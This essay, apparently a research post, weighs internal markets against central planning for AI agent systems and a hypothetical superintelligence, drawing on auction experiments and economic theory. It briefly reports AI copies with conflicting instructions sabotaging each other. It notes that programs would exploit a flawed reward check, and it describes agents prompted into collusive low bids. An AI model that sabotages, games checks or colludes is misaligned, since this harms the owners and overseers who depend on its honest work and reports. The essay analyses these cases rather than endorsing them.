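The models were about equally good at the tasks but differed widely in confidence, so confidence mostly decided which models got work. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both solved 80.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 rarely won because its average forecast was below the two-thirds threshold.

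Gemini's profit of 30 cents per auction is harder to explain. Under the stated rules, an agent that forecast a 93% chance of success on every task and solved 81% of them would make only about 6 cents, so I give the forecasts more weight than the ranking by profit.

Some of the measured error in the forecasts may reflect missing information about the working conditions, which an owner could easily supply. The prompt asked about "one attempt", but in the actual runs the models could execute code, see which tests failed and revise their work. A forecast of 2,909 tokens is plausible for a single written answer. In a later experiment, Fradkin and Krishnan let GPT-5.2 submit only a finished patch, without tools, and it solved 24 of 50 tasks even with a second try. Its average forecast of 63% was too low for the runs with tools and probably too high for the patch-only runs.

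### Knowing the average and knowing the task

To improve the models' forecasts, Fradkin and Krishnan added a short summary of each model's record to its prompt, giving its success rate on the other tasks, its average stated confidence and how far it had underestimated its tokens. The average forecast across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. But the average profit fell from 8.5 cents to 8.2, and the gap to full information narrowed only from 24 cents to 23.

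The record corrects a model's average confidence, but an auction depends on bids that show which tasks a model can solve. A model that states 80% for every task and solves 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its bids give the owner no information beyond what is in the record. The six models did badly by this standard even before the auction. Only the two Claude models forecast better than they would have by always stating their overall success rate, and their squared errors were only 6% and 2% smaller. GPT-5-mini's squared errors were 31% larger than if it had followed that rule.

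A small example shows what better knowledge would be worth. Solving a task is worth 10 to its owner. A cheap model costs 1 per attempt and solves half of all tasks, and an expensive one costs 3 and solves 80%. The expensive model is equally likely to solve a task whether or not the cheap one can.

| Rule | Average gain per task |
|---|---|
| Always use the cheap model | 4.0 |
| Always use the expensive model | 5.0 |
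| Run both at once | 5.0 |
| Auction, if each model knows exactly which tasks it can solve | 7.3 |
| Try the cheap model, then the expensive one if the tests fail | 6.5 |

Fradkin and Krishnan prove that an auction with such perfect predictions never does worse than any of the first three rules. If the models can predict only their averages, the auction can do no better than the best fixed assignment, which here gives 5. The last rule, which isn't part of their comparison, captures most of the auction's advantage without bids, because the tests reveal what the cheap model could not predict. This works for code with good tests, but much less well for a month-long research project with no clear test at the end.

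The leading models have had about a year of development since these tests, so the percentages are probably out of date. Newer work on other kinds of auction suggests that even an accurate estimate may not lead to a good bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models a forecast of the market and a menu of possible bids. The models sometimes passed over the best bid even when the values they had just written down ranked it first, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. Part of the failure came from how the researchers asked for the answer. Phi-mini chose correctly 42% of the time when it had to answer mid-reasoning and 84% when the prompt ended the reasoning first.

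The paper gives two reasons why people don't simply let a calculator bid: a real bidder has other things to weigh, such as an advertiser's goals, and a platform often can't replace an agent that belongs to someone else. The second reason doesn't apply inside a system with one owner, who can attach a calculator or a trained bidding program to every agent.

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent bids by submitting a plan for the task instead of stating its odds of success. The system estimates each plan's cost, a jury of all the agents (including the plan's author) judges its value, and the system assigns the task to the agent whose plan best balances the two. The system learns from past tasks how much weight to give each part of the score. This may well be a sensible way to assign work, since it is often easier to spot flaws in a plan than to predict them. But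 Fradkin and Krishnan point out that it isn't a market, because no agent sets a price based on its own expected success and cost.

### Traders that know their values

Even agents that know exactly what something is worth to them can trade badly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments with language models in place of people. The experiment used a double auction, as many stock exchanges do, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price.

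There were 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each could trade one unit per round and had a private limit between $0.75 and $3.25, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. These limits made supply equal demand at $2, with six trades. The traders could gain up to $7.50 in total each round. A round lasted up to 300 turns, and one randomly chosen agent acted each turn.

The table compares the first and last of five rounds, averaged over ten runs for each model. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2, as a percentage of $2.

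| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Gains achieved, round 1 | Gains achieved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |

Only the smallest model improved steadily, as people did in Smith's experiments, and even its best round was further from the right price than most of Smith's rounds. The larger GPT-5.4 did worst on gains, falling to 36% in the fourth round. Its agents mostly improved on the best offer by a single cent and waited to trade until bids and asking prices had almost met. Closing a $1 gap this way takes 100 turns, so many rounds ended before all the profitable trades had been made. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades.

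The failure probably has little to do with intelligence, since Spencer Star's programs used simple decision rules and reached high efficiency in similar auctions. The agents' prompt had an instruction to maximise profit but no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. An owner who wanted trades to happen could add a rule, such as accepting any offer that leaves a reasonable profit.

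Other experiments were more favourable to language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) had 216 people and several leading models play the same bargaining games, and the people and models achieved similar total gains. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to give away, and Claude agents traded the books for them after a short chat about each person's taste. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Much as in MarketBench, the agents could carry out the exchange but lacked good estimates of value.

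### Low bids that everyone can afford

Agents can also make a price useless by all bidding too cautiously. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a rule that divides a resource among bidders in proportion to their bids, as on the XChange chip. They gave versions of Google's Gemini Pro different instructions and let them bid repeatedly.

In one game, two agents share one unit of a resource, and each values the whole unit at 2. If each agent tries to maximise its profit in the current round only, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.50. Each then gets half the resource, worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.50. Agents instructed to maximise current-round profit settled on these bids.

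Yao and colleagues then told the agents to maximise their total profit over ten rounds, and explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would pay less. They also suggested bidding low as a signal and punishing opponents who took advantage. The agents cut their bids, in one run to 0.10 and 0.20. The lower bidder's profit still rose, from 0.50 to about 0.57. If both had bid 0.10, each would have made 0.90.

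The allocation is still correct in this case, since each agent gets half, but the price is too low. An extra unit of the resource would be worth 2 to either agent. The price per unit, which is the total of the bids, is 1.00 at the equilibrium and 0.20 when both agents bid 0.10. An owner who relied on the price to decide whether to buy more capacity at 0.50 would buy it at the equilibrium and wrongly refuse when the bids are low.

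The prompt spelled out the scheme, so this is weak evidence that agents would arrive at it on their own. In games with more players, the agents also failed to coordinate fully when they could see only the total of the bids. A single owner could therefore discourage collusion by hiding individual bids, or by not instructing its agents to save money that has no use outside the system.

### Auctions against planners

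*Markets, Not Planners*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, argued for markets in August 2026. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the paper's system coordinates language-model agents with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auctions, which extend the second-price rule to several tasks at once. The auctioneer finds the cheapest assignment based on the costs that agents report, then pays each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the cost of everyone else's work.

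With two tasks, three agents and at most one task per agent, the reported costs might be:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 9 |

The cheapest assignment gives task 1 to A and task 2 to B, for a total of 8. Without A, the cheapest assignment would give task 1 to C and task 2 to B, for a total of 11. B's work costs 5 in the current assignment, so A receives 11 − 5 = 6. Without B, the lowest total would be 12, and A's work costs 3, so B receives 12 − 3 = 9. Neither payment depends on the winner's own reported cost, so nobody gains by misreporting.

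Rules of this kind seem to suit language models. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied markets that match participants without prices. It found that rules under which nobody gains by lying work even better with language models than with people. Other rules were more vulnerable because the models were quick to exploit them.

But VCG auctions only make it worthwhile for agents to report what they believe. If A expects a task to cost 3 and it actually costs 30, the auction still gives A the task. The case for markets over planners therefore depends on agents having accurate information that the planner can't get.

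Fradkin and Krishnan directly compared a market with other ways of using the same six models on 50 of their tasks. In the market, each model stated its price and its chance of success, and a program picked the bid with the best expected result for the owner. A failed task could go to a second model. The market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone. To find out whether the bidding or the variety of models had helped, the researchers had a single model, GPT-5.2-pro, assign the tasks instead. That arrangement solved 27. When they ran the market again for comparison, it solved only 23, largely because the overconfident Gemini won too many tasks. With records added to the prompts, the market solved 28.

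These differences are too small to be conclusive, since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks. But they suggest that having several models available, and letting a different one make a second attempt, mattered more than how the system chose among them.

A follow-up experiment, Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, was more favourable to markets. A leading model acting as planner cost four times as much as a market and did worse, while the market matched a single model on quality. But the planner also split up tasks, delegated them, criticised the results and had them revised, so the experiment is evidence against elaborate management more than against central assignment. A cheap planner that made one decision per task, like the router in the earlier test, might have avoided most of the cost.

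*Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions* also reports that a labour market among agents succeeded more often than a central planner, but so far only in simulation. The designers of such a simulation decide how much each agent knows that the planner doesn't, and this largely determines which does better.

A bid with one price and one probability of success may also be the wrong format for both kinds of system, because an agent's chance of success can depend on how much computing it uses. Fradkin and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 better tools and twice as much time, and it solved 35 of the 50 tasks. This took 321 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million for the 24 tasks it had solved alone, or about 29 million for each additional task. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should bid a schedule that lists the chance of success at each budget, so that the owner can give large budgets only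 to the tasks that justify them. Agents would then have to predict their chance of success at many budgets, and they cannot yet predict it very well for one.

### Whether the owner needs to ask

Fradkin and Krishnan raise the fair objection that an owner who runs only a handful of models could test them all instead of relying on their bids. They give two replies. First, even if everything about a model is public, nobody can fully predict from its design how it will do on a particular task. Second, an agent consists of a model plus tools, a working environment and information from its operator, and much of this is hidden from the buyer if the operator is a different company.

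The second reply is convincing for a public market, but it mostly fails inside a system with one owner, who can inspect all of these things. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) argues, much like the second reply, that a central router has the least information about what goes on inside each model. Providers who sell access to their models do know more about them than their customers do, but here the owner is also the provider.

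The first reply is true but insufficient. A model's success is hard to predict, but the owner has a reason to ask the model only if it predicts better than the owner could, and four of the six models predicted less accurately than their own average success rate would have. Even when a model's forecast is useful, the owner can request it, correct it for past overconfidence and assign the task without any payment.

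Trivedi and colleagues point out that measurement gets harder as a system grows. Testing six models on 93 tasks took 558 runs. Testing a thousand kinds of agent on the same tasks would take 93,000, and the owner would have to repeat many of them after changing the agents. An owner can avoid some of this testing by keeping records of ordinary work, which are easy to collect. Fradkin and Krishnan expect the eventual solution to mix the two approaches, with agents bidding and a central program discounting bids from agents whose forecasts have been unreliable.

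The experiments may still be an unfair test of bidding, because the models made their forecasts from the text of the task before starting work, and the central router could read the same text. Hayek's argument is about knowledge that people pick up on the spot. An agent that has spent three hours in a large program and found that half the tests are broken has that kind of knowledge about the next task in the same program. The owner could read the agent's notes, but reading the notes of a thousand agents before every assignment would take much more computation than reading a single number from each. A better experiment would ask agents for bids at that point and give the router only their past records, to test whether the bids contain information that the router lacks.

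## Whether a superintelligence would need internal markets

A superintelligence might be able to read the notes of a thousand agents before every assignment, and those agents might all be copies of one model. To see what a market would still have to do in such a system, it helps to look at why people need markets. Four conditions make trade useful, and a baker who buys flour from a miller meets all of them:

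- Private knowledge: the baker knows roughly how much bread the neighbourhood will eat this week, and the miller doesn't.
- Costly communication: explaining everything relevant to the miller would take the baker all day.
- Differing aims: each wants a larger income, so neither can simply believe what the other says about costs.
- Rivals to trade with: there are other mills and other bakeries, so neither side can charge whatever it likes.

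When a baker and a miller each know things the other doesn't, and sharing it all would take too much communication, they need a compact signal of what flour is worth, such as a price. If they wanted the same thing, they could send the price as a number in a message, and nobody would have to pay it. Payment becomes useful when their aims differ, and competition from rivals keeps the payments reasonable. A system whose parts share the same aims could therefore still need prices without needing traders.

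### Copies that want the same thing

The best-known argument against trade inside an AI system is about aims. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) asks why companies stop growing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work.) In many industries, larger companies have an advantage because they spread their fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, and eventually cancels that advantage.

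Dai attributes much of this cost to differences in values. Managers have to monitor workers, employees put effort into looking useful, and people miss good deals because they can't trust each other's claims. If every worker were an AI that served the chief executive's intentions, nearly all of these costs would disappear. Considering only output, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the entire economy.

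Dai illustrates the gain with a monopolist that doesn't know what each buyer would pay. If it set prices by asking them, they would understate the amount, so it charges everyone the same high price and loses some worthwhile sales, as the lookup table did. Copies with the same values could believe each other's answers, so they wouldn't lose those sales.

A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a similar argument. An AI's modules need not have preferences of their own, whereas a company's employees may take a bribe or leave for a competitor.

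The argument is strong if the copies share their aims, but identical weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) don't guarantee this. Anthropic's three copies with conflicting instructions sabotaged each other. Dai argues that giving each job to the best-suited emulated human brain would bring many different values into the system, while copies of an AI could each specialise and "probably" keep the values of the whole. That seems likely if the copies differ only in their notes, but less likely after months of separate training.

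Setting up a market could also create the differing aims that payments are supposed to manage. A trader, by definition, tries to increase its own balance, so a centre that turned loyal copies into traders would give each copy its own aim.

### Minds that merge

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel extends the argument from aims to knowledge in *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*. People trade partly because they can't merge. Teaching a skill takes years, and a person practising law can't practise medicine at the same time. An AI that had mastered contract law could pass on the relevant weights like a file. Gietelink Oldenziel argues that prices exist because information is scattered and hidden, and contracts exist because people can't verify each other's commitments, so a mind that could observe all its own parts would need neither.

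The essay's evidence is that the same few leading models are best at nearly every task. Specialised systems sometimes beat them, but the next general model usually catches up within months.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company built this way. An AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replaces all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. The copies review every code change and answer every customer. The central version absorbs what they learn, through summaries or direct changes to its weights. Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computation for the central version alone. Patel is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

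Merging does not remove scarcity, though. Copying makes a skill like a lawyer's abundant, but a processor running one job still can't run another. If the central Pichai uses $100 billion of computation, customer service can't use that computation, and something has to determine whether the last billion would do more good elsewhere. Gietelink Oldenziel says property rights exist because such goods need an allocation mechanism. A merged mind would still need one. It could calculate how to allocate its processors without any traders, but the calculation would normally produce shadow prices.

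### Contexts that fill up

Gietelink Oldenziel was responding to a tweet by Séb Krier, who works on AI policy. Krier had written that people who expect a single genius model to do everything overlook that running a model costs money and that its context window (the text it can take in at once) is finite. Krier also thinks that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, not individual genius. Yilun Du, senior author on *Economy of Minds*, expresses a similar hope in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, although auctions seem to account for only a small part of that system's improvement.

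Several commenters on the essay agreed with Krier about contexts. One copy can paste its context into another's, but the receiving window eventually fills up. Suppose 1,000 copies each spend a day on a different project and each end up with 100,000 tokens of notes, for a total of 100 million. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) puts the context windows of the time at up to about a million tokens. A copy with a window of that size would have to compress the notes a hundredfold to hold them all.

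Gietelink Oldenziel replies that a summary is usually enough. This is often true, but whoever writes the summary has to guess which details will matter later. Hayek made the same complaint about statistics.

Copies could instead learn by updating their weights. One commenter points out that the copies would then diverge, so a change that helps one might not work in another. The only safe way to pass on a skill might be to clone the whole copy that has it. Another commenter compares transferring skills to using software libraries, which are easy to copy but take work to integrate and can introduce something harmful.

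The main disagreement is over how much job-specific knowledge there is. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks there is little, because people become competent at most jobs within three years, and much of what they learn is general skill that an AI would already have. The commenters think relevant new contexts will keep appearing at least as fast as models can absorb them. One adds that leading models are best at nearly everything, but not all at once, because each task needs its own context.

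Both sides could be right about different kinds of knowledge. Every copy may know how to do every job, while only one has found out this afternoon that a particular test is broken. Hayek's argument depends on the second kind of knowledge, and some of it would probably remain private inside a superintelligence, at least for as long as it takes to share. This gives the system a reason to use compact signals, and Nisan and Segal's theorem suggests that efficient messages will contain prices of some sort, although private knowledge gives the copies no reason to keep the money.

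Designers might also choose to restrict communication. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that limiting how much data the AGIs in a group can exchange may make the group easier for people to understand.

### A plan too long to tell

Loyal copies can still work badly together. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this in an exchange with Dai. In Shah's experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was so large and complicated that it was hard to understand, not that there was a conflict with the company's goals. Explaining a whole plan to every copy could also take a lot of resources.

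Suppose the plan is 10 million tokens long and each copy processes 100,000 tokens a day. A copy would need 100 days to read the plan once, and the plan would have changed by then.

Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which each division works like a separate company and a chief executive looks for the rare cases where coordinating them brings a gain. Dai's example is that the divisions could charge each other efficient prices instead of profit-maximising ones. So Dai, who argues that one AI could efficiently run an entire economy, still expects it to use prices internally. These would be close to Hirshleifer's transfer prices, which a company sets to benefit the company as a whole.

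Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms. A division could become the only supplier of what it makes, and the company would have no alternative even if the division was inefficient. Dai replied that the centre could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money, unless its benefits to the others outweighed the loss.

Dai admitted that those benefits may be hard to judge. For example, the lookup table is worth keeping even though it makes a loss at an efficient price, but a centre that relied on accounts alone would close it. Separate accounts therefore help most where a division could cover its costs at an efficient price, and someone still has to measure what is contributed by divisions that couldn't.

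By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that differing aims hurt companies more than the other problems do. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly. Dai had asked Hanson what else causes poor coordination, but got no answer.

### One mind or many services

Dai and Gietelink Oldenziel both start from a single mind and ask why anyone would divide it, whereas Eric Drexler, who co-wrote the agoric papers of 1988, starts from separate components. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could reach a superintelligent level as a large collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, without anyone first building a universal mind and then dividing it. Engineers usually build complicated systems by combining components. A self-driving car that can hold a conversation,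 for example, has separate components for vision, planning and speech.

If Drexler is right, a superintelligence would have distinct parts from the start, as the agoric papers assumed. But those parts wouldn't have to trade. In Drexler's account, coordinating the services is itself a service. He also expects learning to be centralised. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, pools the experience of the whole fleet, trains an improved version and sends it to every car, so whatever one car discovers is private knowledge only until the next update. With $N$ cars, experience accumulates $N$ times as fast, and each car bears $1/N$ of the cost of training.

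Shah thought that services trained for separate tasks would probably have conflicting aims. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to favour a single AI over a collection of services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* makes a different objection, that the 2019 report neglected foundation models. Developers train these large models once on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks, so services built on them can share most of their workings. In several of the agent teams of 2026, the lead and its helpers ran on the same model. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler explains that he meant the services model to add to the picture of superintelligence as a single agent, without dismissing concerns about such agents.

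The parts of a system can become extremely specialised without acquiring interests of their own. A liver cell relies on the rest of the body for almost everything it needs and does its narrow job without bargaining. If minds could exchange information as easily as cells exchange chemicals, their parts might specialise in the same way, with only the whole having goals and plans.

Patel uses Coase's theory to predict that AI firms will be much larger, because AI makes it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm. But AI also makes it cheaper to find outside suppliers and check their work, so easier communication alone doesn't determine whether more work will be organized by command or by trade. If a network of firms could coordinate instantly, it would behave much like one big firm.

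### How far the centre can reach

No amount of intelligence will make signals travel faster than light. A centre can make a decision for a distant part only if the answer arrives before the situation has changed:

$$\frac{2d}{c} + t < T,$$

where $d$ is the distance, $c$ is the speed of light (300,000 kilometres a second), $t$ is the time the centre needs to decide, and $T$ is how long the decision can wait. The factor of 2 is there because a report has to reach the centre and an order has to come back.

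| Distance | One way | Round trip | A decision that can wait that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre (200 metres) | 0.7 microseconds | 1.3 microseconds | Which program gets the next hundredth of a second |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 133 milliseconds | Which data centre runs the next training job |
| Earth to Mars (55–400 million km) | 3–22 minutes | 6–44 minutes | Which projects get power next week |

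These are lower limits, because signals take about 50% longer in optical fibre and switches add delays. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give 4.3 to 21 minutes as the round trip to Mars, but those figures fit a one-way trip.

If a decision can wait a hundredth of a second and the centre needs no computing time, the centre can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply from a scheduler on the other side of the world would take about 13 times that long. If a decision can wait an hour, the limit is 540 million kilometres, which is farther than Mars ever gets from Earth.

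On Earth, the time the centre spends thinking probably limits it more than distance does. A language model can easily take several seconds to read a long report and decide what to do, and light could travel round the Earth dozens of times in those seconds. A faster model would reduce $t$, but it would probably also speed up the parts it directs, so their decisions could not wait as long.

Delay is a good reason to make some decisions locally. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite trading firms that place their computers close to the market and drones that may have to react within milliseconds. But a local decision-maker doesn't have to buy or sell resources. An outpost on Mars could run a copy of the system with the same aims and its own scheduler, and decide every hour how to use the outpost's power without asking Earth or paying for anything.

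Prices would be useful for resources the two planets share, such as space on cargo ships. The planner on Earth could announce that a kilogram on the next ship is worth 500 units, and the planner at the outpost could work out whether a 20-kilogram pump justifies 10,000 units or should be built from local materials. Good launch opportunities come about every 26 months, so a price that is 20 minutes old is still accurate. For a resource whose supply or demand changes every minute, the same delay would force price adjustments to be very small, and it would be better to manage each planet's supply locally.

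### Knowledge that trade creates

All of this assumes that knowledge already exists somewhere in the system and only has to reach the right place. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that this misreads Hayek, because much of the knowledge an economy uses doesn't exist until people compete. A planner therefore couldn't collect it, however fast its computers were.

One part of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. In the essay's example, a bank manager meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and changes since earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues. A planner could record such meetings and train a model on them. But somebody would have to choose what to record, and Cosmos Institute argues that this choice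 already requires the judgement the model is supposed to learn.

The essay's other main point is about discovery. In 1979, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, even though the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want it partly because it existed. According to Cosmos Institute, no amount of data about what customers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman.

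The essay is in part a response to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who argue that AI turns local knowledge into something a central office can store and copy. Models make old records usable, learn unspoken skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person could have listed. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a central computer to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to its headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers later decided what each shop would stock.

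Their model has a headquarters and $N$ local managers, each with an asset such as a shop. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which joint direction raises the return on a manager's effort, $\alpha$ the share of the ordinary return that a manager could get without headquarters, and $K$ the number of assets that headquarters can keep track of. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is sure to produce more when

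$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 managers and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of all 1,000 assets, central ownership does better once joint direction raises returns by just over 20%. If it can keep track of only 100, joint direction has to multiply returns by about 12. AI increases $K$, the number of assets headquarters can track, which lowers this threshold. But if the managers can't pass on what they know, local ownership does better in the basic version of the model, as Hayek would have expected.

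The model includes the $\alpha$ term because people put more effort into something they own. Copies that share the centre's aims would not need ownership to motivate them, so for them the model depends mostly on how much the centre can keep track of.

Tacit knowledge is a much weaker objection inside an AI system than in an economy of people. The bank manager can't explain what she noticed, and nobody can copy her. If she were a model, the centre could copy her, including the judgement she can't put into words. Patel makes this point about engineers, whose copies would keep their tacit knowledge. The centre might not understand what the copy knows, but it could use the copy wherever it was needed.

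The Walkman is a better argument for markets, but for markets outside the firm. Morita overruled the doubters inside Sony by authority, not through an internal auction between projects, and the customers who then bought the Walkman were outside the company. A superintelligence could likewise order a hundred copies of itself to try a hundred unpopular ideas, as long as it could tell which ones worked.

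Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions may stay local even if AI makes every decision. They expect local decision-making to do well in turbulent periods, and they note that nobody can specify in advance what every part should do in every situation. An AI agent may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens, but it can have that authority without having its own balance to spend.

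### Rivals and the outside measure

Patel sees a limit to the giant firm in its need to find out what worked. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market economy. Planning may be more efficient in the short run, but a company that grows too large can drift away from what its customers want without noticing.

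*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) applies a similar argument to an AI that plans a whole economy. Such a planner would learn from records of what people chose when they had to pay. If it abolished prices, it would stop producing the data it learns from. The paper presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and states that it would be refuted by a way of finding out what people want without making them give anything up.

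According to a comment on a Forethought episode, a superintelligence could probably take over the computation that markets perform, but would find it harder to replace prices as a way of getting people to reveal what they value. This seems right, though the difficulty applies only to people. A superintelligence's own parts don't have hidden personal tastes, and it can measure how long a lookup takes. So it might need markets for dealing with human society without needing them internally.

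*Crisis without Collapse* also argues that no planner could compute the exact best plan before its data went out of date. Fixed costs and indivisible projects create too many combinations, as with the 30 lookup tables. But the paper grants that markets don't find the exact optimum either, so planning and markets have to be compared as approximations. A superintelligence could try internal auctions as one of several ways to approximate the best plan.

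Internal auctions would need competing bidders, which the centre could easily create by copying a model. Competition between agents kept the chain of payments working in Gemp and colleagues' network of translators. But copies of one model are poor competitors for some purposes. If the model underestimates how long a job will take, its copies will probably do the same and base their bids on the same wrong estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) leaves open the question of how much near-identical models can gain from working together, since human groups benefit from differences among their members.

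Patel suggests another use of rivalry, in which a firm gives more capital and computation to the departments that perform best. This might well be worth doing, but the centre can do it just by comparing results, without the departments buying anything from each other.

### Which conditions call for which method

Genewein and colleagues describe agents that coordinate through auctions and prices, and copies of one agent that a central planner directs over very fast links. They think the useful question is which arrangement arises in which situation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes markets mainly where fully central coordination of AI agents isn't feasible. It also describes a traffic problem in which a planner that controls most of the vehicles can't withstand competition while leaving every participant at least as well off as before. Both requirements matter when the vehicles have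 separate owners, but a system that owns all the vehicles can ignore them because no vehicle can leave.

A superintelligence made of copies of one model with the same aims would probably allocate resources by central command in small groups, and by computed prices once there are too many contexts for the centre to read. Trading between the parts makes sense mainly if they already have aims of their own, either because they came from different owners or because selection for profit shaped them. Fast communication and a more intelligent centre both reduce the need for trade, but differing aims could preserve it in a system of any size.

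| Situation | Private knowledge? | Costly communication? | Differing aims? | Rivals? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in one data centre with shared notes | No | No | No | Not needed | Command |
| A few specialists who can report quickly | Yes | No | No | Not needed | Command, after asking them |
| Millions of copies with different contexts | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Computed prices |
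| An outpost on Mars with the same aims | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Local command, with computed prices for shared cargo |
| Copies with conflicting instructions that the centre can observe | No | No | Yes | Not needed | Command, with limits that the centre enforces |
| One indispensable service that seeks profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Computed prices, based on the centre's own measurements |
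| Many services that seek profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | True trading |

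## How much control the centre gives up

A centre that lets its parts trade still issues the money, sets the budgets and rules, puts reserve prices on its own resources and can shut a program down. It gives up deciding which tasks get done, which programs do them and how much of each they do. In Google's auctions, for example, the company issued the budget dollars and set the reserve prices, but the teams decided by trading which of them would leave the crowded clusters.

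Control over budgets is probably the most important power the centre keeps. *Comparative Ecology* describes a market in which programs pay for the storage and processor time they use, and a funder outside the market returns that money as rewards. Programs survive by being good at earning these rewards, so the funder's criteria determine what the system works on. As the funder, the centre could pay only for end results, such as a proof that passes a computer check, and let traders judge the steps in between. It would then have fairly firm control over the aim but almost none over the method. If the check has a flaw, though, the market will also select for programs that exploit it.

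### A price or an order

When the centre needs something from a program, it can order a fixed amount, or it can offer a price and let the program choose the amount. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two. If the centre knows all costs and benefits, it can get the same result either way. The choice matters when the centre is unsure about costs and can't change the order or price for a while.

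Suppose a program prepares batches of training data, and the centre measures costs and benefits in GPU-hours. It expects the 50th batch each day to cost 10 GPU-hours and to be worth 10, so it plans for 50. But each batch will cost either 4 more or 4 less than expected, with equal probability, and only the program will find out which. The centre can either order 50 batches or pay 10 per batch and let the program keep going until another batch would cost more than 10.

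The table shows two versions of this example. Losses are in GPU-hours a day, compared with what a fully informed centre would achieve.

| Each extra batch raises marginal cost by | Each extra batch lowers marginal benefit by | Batches made at a price of 10 | Loss with the price | Loss with an order for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 46 or 54 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 34 or 66 | 102.4 | 6.4 |

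In the first version, each batch is worth about as much as the next, so variation in the number does little harm, and it is useful that the program makes fewer when they are expensive. In the second, cost hardly depends on the number of batches, so a small unexpected difference in cost changes output by 16 batches, even though the centre badly needs a number close to 50.

Let $c$ be the rate at which marginal cost rises, $b$ the rate at which marginal benefit falls, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of marginal cost (16 here). Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over an order is then

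$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(c - b)}{2c^2}.$$

The price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. It gains 6 in the first version and loses 96 in the second. Weitzman points out that a price can be disastrous whenever costs are nearly flat or benefits drop sharply, but has a very large advantage only in a narrow set of cases. A centre that is unsure of both slopes therefore has some reason to give orders.

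The benefit of one more unit falls steeply where parts have to fit together. Weitzman's example is a special ball bearing that a company makes only for itself. If the company makes too few, other machines stand idle, and if it makes too many, the surplus goes into storage. A training run that uses exactly 50 batches a day is similar. If the company can buy and sell the part outside at a fixed price, one more is worth that price, and an internal price works well. So a centre can safely give up control of the amount for things it can easily buy, sell or substitute, but should be more careful with specialised components.

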